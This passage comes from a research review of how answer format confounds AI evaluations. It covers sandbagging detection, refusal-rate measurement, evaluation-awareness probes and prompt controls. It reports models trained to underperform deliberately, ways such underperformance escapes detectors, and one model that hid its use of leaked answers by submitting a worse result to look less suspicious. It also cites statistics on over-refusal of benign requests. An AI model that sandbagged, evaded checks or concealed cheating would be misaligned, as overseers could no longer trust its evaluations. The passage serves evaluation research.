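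The entropy check would flag a model as suspicious if the entropy of its answers was below 0.90 and one letter made up more than 40% of them. It raised no false alarms when the two Llama models were given real options with a nonsense question, or were told to pick any option. But when asked for a random letter without a question, each model gave the same letter every time. In the work by Wang and colleagues, an example ending in "Answer: C" caused first-token scoring to record C for about 85% of a Llama 2 model's choices. That model would have failed an entropy check even though nobody had asked it to underperform.

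No one yet knows how often the check would raise a false alarm on ordinary tests. The strongest evidence for it comes from two closely related 8-billion-parameter models that were explicitly told to do badly. Testers worry most about more capable models, which could choose wrong answers by their content and leave the letter distribution unchanged, so the check may be least useful for those models.

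### Low scores caused by format

A model can score low because the scoring program can't read its answers, even if it has no letter preference and isn't underperforming deliberately. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions correctly, but the program can't read 30% of its replies and marks them wrong. If the unreadable replies are as likely to be correct as the others, the model will score 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%. A tester who expected 80% might suspect sandbagging.

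The same failure can even push a score below chance. If a model guesses on 500 ten-option questions and the program can read only 30% of the replies, the program will mark about 15 as correct. That is more than five standard deviations below the expected 50, even though the model isn't avoiding correct answers. Testers should report unreadable replies separately and calculate chance only from the readable ones. In Cacioli's third study, the program couldn't read at most 3 of 2,000 replies per condition, so unreadable replies can't explain the study's results.

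### Larger models

Larger models can underperform more selectively. According to Cacioli's summary, *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2025) found that leading models of the time could do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general performance. If both kinds of test use the same layout, a letter preference is a poor explanation for that pattern, because it should lower both scores.

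Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) looked for hidden ability instead of a suspicious score. They added random noise to the weights of models of various sizes and found that the noise could considerably improve the multiple-choice results of models prompted or fine-tuned to sandbag. Such a gain suggests that a model could have done better than its original score, whether or not that score was below chance.

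A model can learn to underperform without going below chance. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a Gemma-2 model trained to do badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contained a trigger. Without the trigger, its accuracy was close to random, so the below-chance test would have missed it. The paper's method detected an anomaly in the model's activations.

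*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test of human investigators. One team prepared five models, two of which, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama-3.3-70B trained to underperform on some tests. A password restored their performance, which showed that they still had the ability. Another team had to find the underperforming models. It classified only one of the five correctly in the first phase, and two when it was also allowed to train the models.

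Cedar underperformed by imitating a weaker model, so its mistakes looked like ordinary mistakes. A good imitation should also match the weaker model's letter distribution, and then neither a below-chance test nor an entropy check would detect the underperformance.

The investigators also suspected all three harmless models in the first phase. One was a copy of the small model they used as a trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing. They expected a model of its apparent size to do better, so its ordinary failures looked suspicious. An AI agent that read transcripts for them accused another harmless model partly because it had scored 49.9%, "almost exactly 50%", although 50% has no special meaning on a test with four options. Oak often failed by making faulty calls to software tools, but the harmless reference model sometimes did the same.

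Training on a single correct demonstration fully restored the performance of both underperforming models. It was the investigators' best method, but it also added 10 points to one harmless model's accuracy on hard science questions and to the reference model's accuracy on a reasoning test. A demonstration shows a model what a good reply looks like, so part of any gain could come from better formatting. The size of the gain can also mislead, since Oak improved by about 36 points on the test it had been trained to fail, whereas its password restored only 13.

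Other methods had similar difficulties. Adding noise to the weights improved performance slightly more on tasks where Cedar and Oak were underperforming than on tasks where they weren't (by average factors of 1.09 and 1.04). This difference is too small to identify a sandbagger. Deception probes gave a useful signal for Cedar, but they also reacted to harmless habits that the first team had trained into two models, such as using double negatives and repeating the answer options.

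Asking the model directly is no more reliable. Cooney and colleagues asked ordinary models 11 yes-or-no questions about whether they sandbagged. Llama-3.1-8B falsely said yes to 6 and Llama-3.3-70B to 3, while three other models made no false confessions. A preference for "yes" could produce false confessions, just as a preference for E could look like sandbagging. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an add-on trained to make models report behaviors they have learned. With it, Taylor and colleagues' underperforming models reported something like sandbagging in 33.0% of replies, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not sandbag. The rates differ, but a single confession would be weak evidence because models that did not sandbag also confessed.

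Comparing wordings can show that a model behaves differently when a question looks like part of a test. *Playing Dumb* used biosecurity questions written in two versions, one formal like an exam and one casual like a question from a user. The accuracy of leading models told to sandbag differed by more than 50% between the two. To use this difference to detect sandbagging, a tester would need to know how much the wording changes accuracy without such instructions, since layout alone can affect a model's answers.

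*Propensities Please* (2026) uses a stricter definition of sandbagging that rules out many innocent explanations. The model is told that developers will remove some of its capabilities if it answers too many questions correctly. A wrong answer counts as sandbagged only if the same model answered the question correctly under a plain prompt and a judge model that reads the whole transcript, including the reasoning, finds that the error was deliberate. The first condition excludes questions the model never answered correctly, and the second should exclude errors that come from a letter preference or a misread instruction.

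That definition will miss a model that underperforms without writing down its reasons, and it depends on the judge's interpretation. Anthropic relied on similar judgments when it checked Claude Opus 4.6 by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for signs such as refusal or deliberate inaccuracy, according to a passage from the company's report quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

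Open-ended work can give clearer evidence of intent than multiple-choice tests because the model's output may include its reason for acting. *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes how the model used leaked answers to train some unfairly accurate models, then submitted a worse one "so as to appear less suspicious." A preference for certain letters could not explain that choice. Still, the model seems to have been hiding its cheating rather than its ability.

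## Does a refusal rate measure willingness or the answer format?

A refusal is usually easier to spot than sandbagging, because the model writes that it won't answer. But the refusal rate still depends on how testers identify refusals and whether the answer format allows them.

### What each way of counting misses

The cheapest method doesn't need a reply at all. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, noticed that each chat model they studied began most of its refusals with one of a few tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot". They estimated the probability of a refusal by adding up the probabilities of those tokens at the start of the reply:

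P(refusal) = Σ P(t | request), summed over the typical opening tokens t

Arditi and colleagues then took the log-odds, log[P / (1 − P)], which separates values close to 0 or 1 more clearly. The result is positive when a refusal is more likely than not. The set of tokens contained only "I" for the Gemma and Llama models, and the openings of "I'm sorry" and "As an AI" for Qwen. They used the formula to filter prompts and to compare many experimental settings quickly, but considered reading full replies more accurate.

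The formula fails when a model opens its refusals differently, or when it opens helpful replies the same way, as in "I'm happy to help". Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, checked this on two newer models. With Llama-3.1-8B, 99.5% of refusals and 1.7% of other replies began with "I". Because the other replies were about nine times as common, they made up roughly 13% of all replies that began with "I". Qwen3-8B refused only 1.3% of the time, and about 40% of its replies with a typical refusal opening were not refusals.

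The 99.5% figure is also partly a result of how Epifantsev and colleagues identified refusals. They searched for phrases such as "I cannot", which themselves begin with "I", so their check would miss a refusal that used neither the expected opening nor the expected phrase.

Phrase searches can also misclassify replies. Arditi and colleagues used a list of 12 phrases, including "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", and counted a reply as a refusal if any of them appeared anywhere in it. When they asked one version of Llama 3 for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, it explained that the Earth is round. The search counted this as compliance, although the reply didn't contain the requested evidence. The search would also count a reply as a refusal if it opened with a disclaimer such as "As an AI" but then gave the requested help.

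How well a phrase search detects refusals depends on how uniformly the model words them. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compared a phrase search with a panel of three model judges on 150 replies about protein design, and the two agreed on 146. The other four were hedged refusals that the search missed. Many refusals in that study probably followed a few fixed templates, which a phrase search can easily detect.

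*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) defends phrase matching for XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. It cites an earlier comparison in which phrase matching came close to the judgments of three human annotators on this test. A classifier that looks for harmful content would be a poor substitute, because a polite refusal of a harmless request contains nothing harmful. For one fine-tuned Gemma model, phrase matching gave a refusal rate of 36.0% and the harm classifier gave 0%.

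For the base version of Gemma, the order was reversed, with the classifier giving the higher rate (3.2% against 0.4%). Nguyen and colleagues suggest that base models don't reliably use stock refusal phrases. That is plausible, but the classifier looks for harmful content, so the replies it counted are not necessarily refusals. Nguyen and colleagues also had to remove some models' written reasoning before looking for refusals, since a model can consider refusing and then answer.

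A phrase search is therefore reasonable for an instruction-tuned model that refuses in stock phrases, once people have checked a sample of its replies, including some the search didn't flag. Each model and format needs its own sample. The scoring method can also change a study's conclusions. Gringras found that keyword scoring would have altered four of five results. Small differences deserve caution even with a good search. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the same Gemma model twice with matched settings and no random sampling, its responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

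Model judges can recognize indirect wording and distinguish kinds of refusal, but they can also fail badly. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to classify the reasons models gave for refusing, and its labels had moderate to high agreement with human labels on 100 examples. In a supplementary test by Weidener and colleagues, however, one judge labeled 58.1% of replies "non-responsive", including long technical answers, while the other two judges used that label for 17.3% and 10.5%. A tester who relied on that judge alone and counted non-responsive replies as refusals would conclude that most of the replies were refusals.

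Some refusals come from a provider's filter, which may block the request or the reply before the user sees anything. Weidener and colleagues recorded blocked replies as direct refusals on grounds of safety policy, without sending them to the judges. This matches the user's experience, since the user gets no answer either way, but it doesn't show what the model would have written. They found that 99.8% of the refusals by Anthropic's models cited safety policy, which they took as a sign of a few standard templates. If many of those replies were blocked, the figure partly results from their own coding rule. They do say that their results describe the whole service a customer reaches, which may include filters, and not the model alone.

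### Why models rarely refuse to pick a letter

All of these methods assume that a model has a chance to refuse, but it may not do so when a test asks for a single letter. Epifantsev and colleagues studied this with WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 four-option questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. They gave the models each question both in its original format, with an instruction to output only a letter, and in an open-ended format that left out the options. They rewrote about a fifth of the questions to make sense without the options.

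Neither model refused more than a handful of the multiple-choice questions, even among those that Llama refused in at least six of ten open-ended attempts. Llama picked the correct option for these frequently refused questions about as often as for questions it never refused, so its open-ended refusals weren't due to not knowing the answers.

However, the team measured refusal differently in the two formats. They searched open-ended replies for refusal phrases, but counted a multiple-choice refusal only if the most probable first token was something other than A, B, C or D. If a model gave "B" a probability of 45% and the opening of a refusal 40%, this measure would record an answer, although the model would refuse in 40% of sampled replies. This difference in measurement can't explain much of the gap in Llama, because the opening token of a refusal had a probability below 1% in multiple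 choice, even on questions Llama mostly refused when they were open-ended.

Reading a single token also doesn't show what the model would have written after the letter. But unlike ordinary first-token scoring, this measure can detect a refusal.

To find where in the models the difference arises, Epifantsev and colleagues used a tuned lens, a small trained translator for each layer that turns the layer's activations into a prediction of the next token. Llama-3.1-8B processes text through 32 successive layers and Qwen3-8B through 36. The table shows the layers in which each prediction formed.

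| Prediction | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct letter (multiple-choice) | 15–18 | 22–25 |
| Opening of a refusal (open-ended) | 11–25 | 16–35 |

In multiple choice, the probability of a refusal opening stayed near zero in every layer. Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that a fast process for choosing a letter pre-empts a slower one that leads to refusal. The order of the layers fits this explanation only loosely. In the open-ended format, Llama's refusals begin to build up around layer 11, several layers before the letter emerges in multiple choice. If the letter process were simply finishing first, some build-up toward refusal should be visible in multiple choice before the letter emerges. Its absence suggests that the prompt has already had its effect by then.

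The second measurement points the same way. The team computed a "refusal direction" for each layer by subtracting the average activations for requests the model answered from the average for requests it refused:

r = mean(activations | refused) − mean(activations | answered)

They then measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the activations for each WMDP question, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction. At layer 11 of Llama, questions that it mostly refused had a similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 when they were open-ended and about a third of that, 0.035 to 0.038, when they were multiple-choice. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03 and clearly harmful ones 0.34, so multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics were barely distinguishable from harmless prompts by this measure.

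Some of that drop could come from the layout, since a list of options and a different system prompt also change the activations. Harmless questions in the same multiple-choice layout would be the right comparison. There may also be more than one refusal direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 categories, including unsafe requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond a model's abilities. The similarity between these directions was typically only 0.4 to 0.6, so a low similarity to one of them doesn't rule out a refusal of another kind.

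In the third test, the team intervened on attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. They identified the ten heads that contributed most to the probabilities of the four letters. When they disabled these heads in Llama, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 77% to 64% or 65%, and the probability of a refusal's opening token rose from under 1% to about 5%. Disabling random heads in the same layers changed little.

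Epifantsev and colleagues regard this as causal evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. Probabilities must add up to 100%, so anything that makes the letters less likely makes other tokens more likely, whether or not the model has become more inclined to refuse. The random heads don't control for this, because disabling them left the letters about as likely as before. A better control would lower the letters' probability by the same amount in some other way and check whether refusals still gained more probability than other openings. Even after the intervention, Llama was far more likely to answer than to refuse.

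One test used 154 questions that Llama mostly refused when they were open-ended but answered correctly in multiple choice. When the prompt contained only the question and options, the probability that Llama would begin its reply with a refusal was about 50%. Adding a sentence saying that the question was multiple choice left the probability between 34% and 52%. Adding an instruction to reply with only a letter cut it to about 5%, regardless of where the instruction appeared in the prompt or which of three wordings was used. So the missing refusals were due mainly to the required form of the reply rather than to the options.

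This last result also held for Qwen, but most of the other evidence from Qwen is weak. Qwen refused so rarely that only 67 questions could be used to compare activations, and the similarities were close to zero in both formats. Disabling its letter-choosing heads didn't bring refusals back. The paper's limitations section suggests that the intervention also failed under the system prompt that forces a letter, which is the case the paper most needs to explain.

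### Is choosing a letter the same act as answering?

One could object that choosing a letter and writing an answer are different tasks. Someone who poses a four-option question already has the correct answer in front of them, so they learn at most which option it is from the model's choice. A written answer may add explanations, context and practical detail. A developer could sensibly want a model to choose the letter but decline to write the answer. Both refusal rates would then be correct, and the gap between them would reflect policy rather than measurement error.

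If Llama refused less often because the listed options make an answer less informative, showing it the options should have been enough to lower its refusal rate. In the experiment with the parts of the prompt, it still refused about half the time when it saw the options without the instruction to answer with a letter. But without that instruction it could write a long reply, so the results fit well with a policy that depends on how much the reply would reveal.

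Evidence from inside the model can't settle the question either. Epifantsev and colleagues found a low similarity to the refusal direction and no build-up towards a refusal. The answer format may have suppressed the refusal, but a model that saw no need to refuse because it treats choosing a letter as harmless would probably show much the same activations.

Questions of opinion would be a better test, because the letter alone reveals the full answer. Suppose a model declines to say in writing which of two parties it prefers, but picks one when told to reply with a letter. The letter reveals what the model declined to write, so a policy about how much information to give can't explain the difference. If the model declined in both formats, the policy explanation for the hazardous questions would become more convincing.

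Whichever explanation is right, the multiple-choice results aren't evidence of how often a model would refuse to explain the same material. The lack of refusals does help WMDP measure knowledge, which is its purpose, because a refusal would count as a wrong answer and make a capable model look ignorant.

### Refusing often and refusing selectively

With open-ended requests, a high refusal rate may only mean that a model refuses everything. Weidener and colleagues designed RefusalBench to distinguish blanket refusal from selective refusal. They wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests that shared the same task but differed in the protein. The benign version used an ordinary human protein, the "dual-use" version used a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism, and the borderline version fell between them. Nineteen models responded to each of the 141 requests five times in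 May 2026.

Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. To measure how well a model distinguished between requests, the team used Youden's J:

J = refusal rate on dual-use requests − refusal rate on benign requests

J is the refusal rate on dual-use requests minus the rate on benign ones, so a model that refuses everything and a model that refuses nothing both score 0. Kimi K2.6 refused 95.3% of the dual-use requests and 91.5% of the benign ones, so its J was only 0.038. Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% of the dual-use requests and 3.0% of the benign ones, which gave it the highest J, 0.787, although it ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than Opus 4.5 overall, but both refused every dual-use request. The whole increase came from the other requests, mostly benign ones, and J fell from 0.671 for Opus 4.5 to 0.234 for Opus 4.7.

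This is strong evidence that the refusal rate alone is a bad way to rank models. Whether J ranks them correctly is less certain, because it counts refusing a dual-use request as correct. Those requests described legitimate research, and a developer might reasonably want a model to help with them. Weidener and colleagues also tried 15 requests with no legitimate framing, which they thought any well-aligned model should refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 96.0% of these but only 17.0% of the dual-use requests. Its J was 0.132 with the dual-use requests and 0.922 with the others. Grok ranked first in both cases, but many of the models below it changed places. Weidener and colleagues all work for one company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and are open about their concern with refusals that interrupt research, though that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

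A single refusal rate also depends on which replies a tester counts as refusals. The paper is inconsistent about this, counting direct refusals and non-responsive replies in its methods section, direct and indirect refusals in its results, and all three in a supplement. A fourth, lenient measure also counts partial help with explicit hedging. The table applies each rule to the published breakdown of replies to dual-use requests.

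| Model | Direct or non-responsive | Direct or indirect | All three | All three or partial help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 81.7% | 81.7% | 81.7% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 9.0% | 17.0% | 19.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 31.0% | 42.1% | 45.9% | 67.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 40.9% |

Grok and Gemini gave full help equally often, in 16.2% of replies, yet their refusal rates differ by more than 60 percentage points under the first three rules and hardly at all under the last. Grok declined outright where Gemini usually hedged and helped in part. Nine of the 18 leading models refused fewer than half of the dual-use requests but gave partial help with at least a tenth of them. Partial help can be either a detailed answer with a warning or a harmless remark on a related subject, so someone has to read the replies rather than count them all as refusal or all as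 compliance.

Refusal rates can't replace reading the outputs. Across the 32 models in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, the refusal rate had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the share of outputs that automated screening flagged as risky. The few models that refused nearly everything produced almost nothing risky, but some weak models that refused little also produced little of concern because they couldn't do the task.

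### Refusals missing from tests of bias

Refusals can also distort measurements of social bias. Researchers often discard them before scoring, since a reply like "I can't assist with that request" seems to contain nothing to score. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) examined what this removes by giving three small models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. One set of prompts asked how the model would feel about a social situation, such as renting a room to the person, and the other asked what action to take.

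Only Llama 3.1 8B refused. In the first set, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 2.15. In the second, it refused 58 about North Koreans and 33 about Americans, a ratio of 1.76. Discarding refusals from an audit would hide this difference. The difference may not reflect prejudice about nationality, since mentions of North Korea could trigger caution about sanctions, but users asking about North Koreans would get less help either way.

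Kashif and colleagues then put the refusals back and scored all the replies with seven bias-detection tools: two word lists, a toxicity classifier and four model judges. None identified the difference in refusals. For most of the tools that could tell replies apart, adding the refusals made the replies look *less* biased against the more-refused group. For example, suppose a judge flags 40% of the answers about one group and 20% of those about another. If the model refuses half the requests about the first group and none about the second, and the judge flags none of the refusals, then the judge will flag 20% of the replies about each group and the disparity will disappear.

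One word list, HurtLex, appeared to detect the refusals only because the software split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" was on the list of hurtful words. When the researchers removed that entry, the effect vanished. A judge based on Llama sometimes identified a refusal as unequal service, but it assessed one reply at a time, so its individual judgments couldn't show which group the model refused more often.

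Counting the refusals separately for each group solves this if the count is right. In the second set of prompts, the search missed 20 of Llama's refusals because they had a curly apostrophe in "can't" instead of a straight one. Before the team corrected this, the count for North Koreans was 38 refusals instead of 58, and the ratio was 1.15 instead of 1.76.

Counting disclaimers as refusals would have hidden the other disparity almost completely. In the first set, 28 replies about Americans and 8 about North Koreans began with a disclaimer that the model was an AI but then answered the question. Kashif and colleagues counted these as answers. A search that counted them as refusals would have found 48 refusals for Americans and 51 for North Koreans, a ratio of 1.06. Kashif and colleagues recommend recording such replies as a third category, separate from refusals and ordinary answers.

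## Which prompting and design controls work?

When format is a confound, the strongest control is to vary it independently of the property the tester wants to measure, so that each format appears both with and without the property.

### Crossing format with the property

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) applied this design to probes for evaluation awareness. Researchers usually train such probes to distinguish benchmark questions from users' requests. Benchmark questions have rigid layouts, often with lettered options, so a probe may learn only the layout.

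Devbunova put together four groups of prompts. The test questions in benchmark format came from MMLU, ARC and the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. The ordinary requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote some of them as benchmark questions. The free-form test prompts were the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations.

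The standard probe was trained on Llama-3.1-8B activations from only two of these groups: tests in benchmark format and requests in free form. The table shows how many prompts each probe labeled as tests.

| Probe | Tests, benchmark format | Tests, free form | Requests, benchmark format | Requests, free form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| Trained on all four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 7.2% | 0.0% |

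To find the average effect of format, compare the two formats within each context. To find the average effect of context, compare tests with requests within each format. For the standard probe:

format = ½ × [(98.8 − 0.0) + (94.5 − 0.0)] = 96.7 points

context = ½ × [(98.8 − 94.5) + (0.0 − 0.0)] = 2.2 points

For the probe trained on all four groups, the effect of format is 2.9 points and the effect of context is 95.7 points. The format effect averages −1.5 points among tests and +7.2 among requests, which partly cancel, so testers should publish all four numbers.

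Devbunova matched the lengths of the two training groups, so length doesn't explain the standard probe's errors. Formal tone doesn't explain them either, because the probe labeled almost none of the requests as tests after they were rewritten in academic language with their layout unchanged. In the first benchmark-style rewrites, DeepSeek-V3 had accidentally filled in answers, and the probe labeled only 55% to 70% of these rewrites as tests. Removing the answers raised the figure to about 94%, so this small flaw had hidden much of the effect.

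Some of the 94.5% may not be errors. Users seldom write questions with four lettered options, so it is reasonable for a model to classify such a question as a test. Devbunova's labels record where a prompt came from, even when its text suggests a different source.

### What the repaired probe learned

The repaired probe appears to perform very well, but its four groups of prompts still differ in their sources. All the requests came from ShareGPT, and all the tests came from elsewhere. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote only requests, so its style is another clue. The probe could therefore get nearly every label right by recognizing the source, and testing on held-out prompts wouldn't reveal this because they came from the same sources.

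The free-form tests make this explanation likely. The probe labeled every opening line from everyday conversations as a test, although these lines give almost no sign of testing. It did not flag any of the 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests used in safety testing. Some misses would be understandable, since a real user could send a harmful request, but a probe that detected testing should not miss all of them while flagging every conversational opening.

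As a further check, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave Devbunova's prompts to other models. The models had to say whether a prompt came from a test, and the best of 32 runs had an AUROC of 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B, the model behind Devbunova's probe, scored 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts but 0.491 on these prompts, about the same as guessing.

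A model may represent something it doesn't report, so Nayan and colleagues also used probes. On ten Gemma models, probes trained on other prompts had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.75 on Devbunova's data, even at the best layer. That is far below the near-perfect separation of the probe trained on the same sources. The models and the probes differed too, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the source contributed.

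Nayan and colleagues also trained a probe on questions about developer oversight, and it kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on reworded questions. They take this as evidence that the signal does not depend on format. But the reworded questions came from the same data set as the training questions, and probes trained on other prompts reached an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.86 on that data set.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, removed source differences from the training data by using 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was "talking to a real user" or "talking to an AI evaluator". In each of six models, a probe trained on these pairs distinguished real conversations from MASK prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, though it fell below chance at several other layers. These test prompts again came from different sources.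 A more convincing experiment would put several sources in each of Devbunova's four groups and hold back whole sources for testing.

### Averaging over many wordings

Most benchmarks give every model the same wording of the instructions. In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks with many paraphrases of each instruction, for about 6.5 million test cases. On 15 of the 25 tasks with automatically generated paraphrases, they found two valid wordings that ranked the models in mostly opposite orders.

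Those models are old, and strict answer matching probably caused some of the variation. But wording still affects newer models, even when judges score the replies. On *AlienBench* (2026), which measures novelty in model outputs, Mistral Large 4 had the largest change in score, with 5.16 for the original wording and between 5.27 and 7.97 for five alternatives. The alternatives average 6.9, so the original wording was unusually unfavorable to this model.

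Mizrahi and colleagues recommend different summaries for different purposes. The average over wordings shows how a model usually performs, and the maximum shows what it can do with a well-chosen prompt. They also combine the two:

combined score = maximum × [1 − (maximum − average)]

On a rhyming task, one Falcon model scored 0.74 with its best wording but only 0.17 on average. Its combined score multiplies the best score by 1 minus the gap between the two, which gives 0.74 × 0.43 = 0.32.

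The maximum score across wordings is useful when checking for sandbagging, because success under any wording is evidence of ability. Testers should confirm it on new questions, since the best of many wordings may have scored highest by chance. For honesty or safety, the average is more informative, because the maximum reflects only the wording that makes the model look best.

Averaging scores over several wordings of a prompt reduces the error that comes from using only one. If scores vary between wordings with a standard deviation of 8 points, the average over 16 randomly chosen wordings has a standard error of 2 points. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the wordings share. If they all ask for a letter as the answer, and this lowers the score by 10 points, the average will be 10 points too low.

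Bad paraphrases can add a new bias. About 10% of the automatic paraphrases for one benchmark and 16% for another were invalid, though leaving them in barely changed the rankings. This result is less reassuring for refusal tests, because a paraphrase can keep the task the same but make the request sound more or less harmful.

Testers can also paraphrase the listed answers. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scores each answer by its most probable paraphrase, which narrowed the gaps between English and Spanish scores in models with 70 to 120 billion parameters. This keeps an awkward wording from lowering an answer's score but doesn't remove surface form competition. In the seasons example, even the most probable correct wording scores below the misconception.

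### Shuffling the options

Shuffling the answer options keeps the answer key from favoring a model's preferred letter. When the correct answers fall equally often on every letter, a model that always picks A scores the same as one that always picks D. Random shuffling achieves this balance only on average, but rotating the options so that each appears once under every letter achieves it exactly. Rotation takes four runs for four options, while using every possible order would take 24 runs for four options and more than 3.6 million for ten.

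Shuffling the answer options doesn't remove a model's preference for certain letters. Suppose a model could answer 80% of four-option questions correctly but picks by letter alone on 20% of them, regardless of difficulty. With shuffled options, it will score about 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 25% = 69%. Shuffling makes comparisons fairer between models that prefer different letters, but this model's score is still 11 points too low.

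In the lettered seasons question, the model gives the tilt answer 37% when it is option B and 90% when it is option A. Averaging the two orders gives 63.5%, but dividing out the letter preference gave about 70%. A vote over the two orders ties because the model picks A both times, so each answer gets one vote. Testers should therefore keep the results for each order, as Cacioli did when rotating the options revealed that Llama kept choosing the same few letters.

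Shuffling can also disrupt options that depend on their position, such as "all of the above" or numbers listed in order. It doesn't remove clues in the content, such as the odd one out in TruthfulQA.

### Fixing the answer format

An instruction such as "reply with only a letter" makes answers uniform in layout and easy to read, but it can change the behavior the tester wants to measure. Epifantsev and colleagues found that it cut Llama's probability of refusing certain hazardous questions from about 50% to 5%.

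Nayan and colleagues found that requiring replies in JSON can also shift the answers. Models judged whether prompts came from testing or from real use. With the JSON instruction, the accuracy of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct fell by 75.5 points on test prompts and rose by 98 points on real-use prompts. The model went from labelling nearly all the real-use prompts as tests to labelling almost none of them that way. Its overall accuracy rose by only 11 points because the two changes largely cancelled out.

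The JSON instruction also asked for step-by-step reasoning and warned that this reasoning "will be evaluated", which could affect a model's judgment about whether it is being tested. The exact effects are also uncertain, because the paper reports a gain of 6.5 points for Gemma-3-12B in one table and a loss of 8.2 in another. Anyone who requires a fixed format should also run some questions without the instruction and compare the meanings of the replies.

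Solved examples can show the format without an explicit instruction. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, gave base models four examples per prompt. For Llama-3.2-1B, this raised the average score from 0.051 to 0.192, where 1 means the reply fully overlaps with the reference answer. Examples help most when a model would otherwise give the wrong kind of reply. They can also push a model toward a particular answer, as the sample ending in "Answer: C" did with Llama 2, so testers should vary the answers in their examples.

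### A comparison of robustness methods

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk et al., 2025) compares an ordinary two-example prompt with five methods for reducing sensitivity to format. The comparison covers 52 multiple-choice and classification tasks and eight open models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. The formats differ in punctuation, spacing, capitalization and option labels. Sensitivity is measured by spread, the difference between a model's best and worst accuracy over ten formats.

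| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Subtracts each label's average log-probability over a batch of questions | Smaller spread in 6 of 8 models, higher accuracy in all 8 |
| Averaging over formats | Averages the label probabilities from several formats | Smaller spread in 4 of 8 models, lower accuracy |
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | Trains the model on the same content in different formats | Smaller spread in 1 of 8 models, much higher accuracy |
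| Fine-tuning with a consistency penalty | Also penalizes differences between formats | Larger spread and lower accuracy than fine-tuning without the penalty |
| Sensitivity-aware decoding | Penalizes answers that change when random tokens change | Worst average rank for prediction quality |

Batch calibration did best, but it assumes that the correct labels are fairly balanced. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one label correct for 90% of the questions, its performance fell more than that of any other method. Similarly, in a truthfulness test where 90% of the statements are false, calibration would push the model's verdicts toward an even split, even if the model had rightly judged most of them false.

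In all eight models, written answers varied more with format than likelihood-scored answers did. This seems to contradict Hua and colleagues, who found that likelihood scoring exaggerated the variation. The results probably differ because Seleznyov and colleagues required written answers to match exactly after some clean-up, whereas Hua and colleagues used a judge.

The larger models' accuracy varied much less across formats. On ten of the tasks, the average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 19.0 for Qwen-2.5-7B. The larger models' accuracy still varied by 8 to 10 points on some individual tasks. Taking a majority vote over several formats reduced the average spread to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, with no loss of accuracy. Newer models have overtaken GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, so these figures indicate the effect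 of scale rather than current performance.

Majority voting doesn't require access to a model's probabilities, so it is practical for commercial models. But it hides disagreement, because an answer chosen in six of ten formats looks the same as one chosen in all ten. Researchers testing belief should report the share of votes as well as the winning answer.

Training a model to ignore format is a less promising control. Sadrieh and Štefánik tested several training methods on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the gap between the best and worst wording was still 40% to 57% of performance. Their word-overlap score may exaggerate this gap because it penalizes correct answers that are worded unexpectedly.

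### Asking for a belief before applying pressure

Ren and colleagues establish a model's belief for MASK by repeating a neutral question and, for yes-or-no items, adding indirect ones. They don't count a lie when the answers conflict. Repeating a question catches answers that vary at random, but only the indirect questions test whether the belief stays the same when the wording changes, and numerical items have no indirect questions. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), one of MASK's six types of scenario supplies the facts in the prompt and skips the belief questions.

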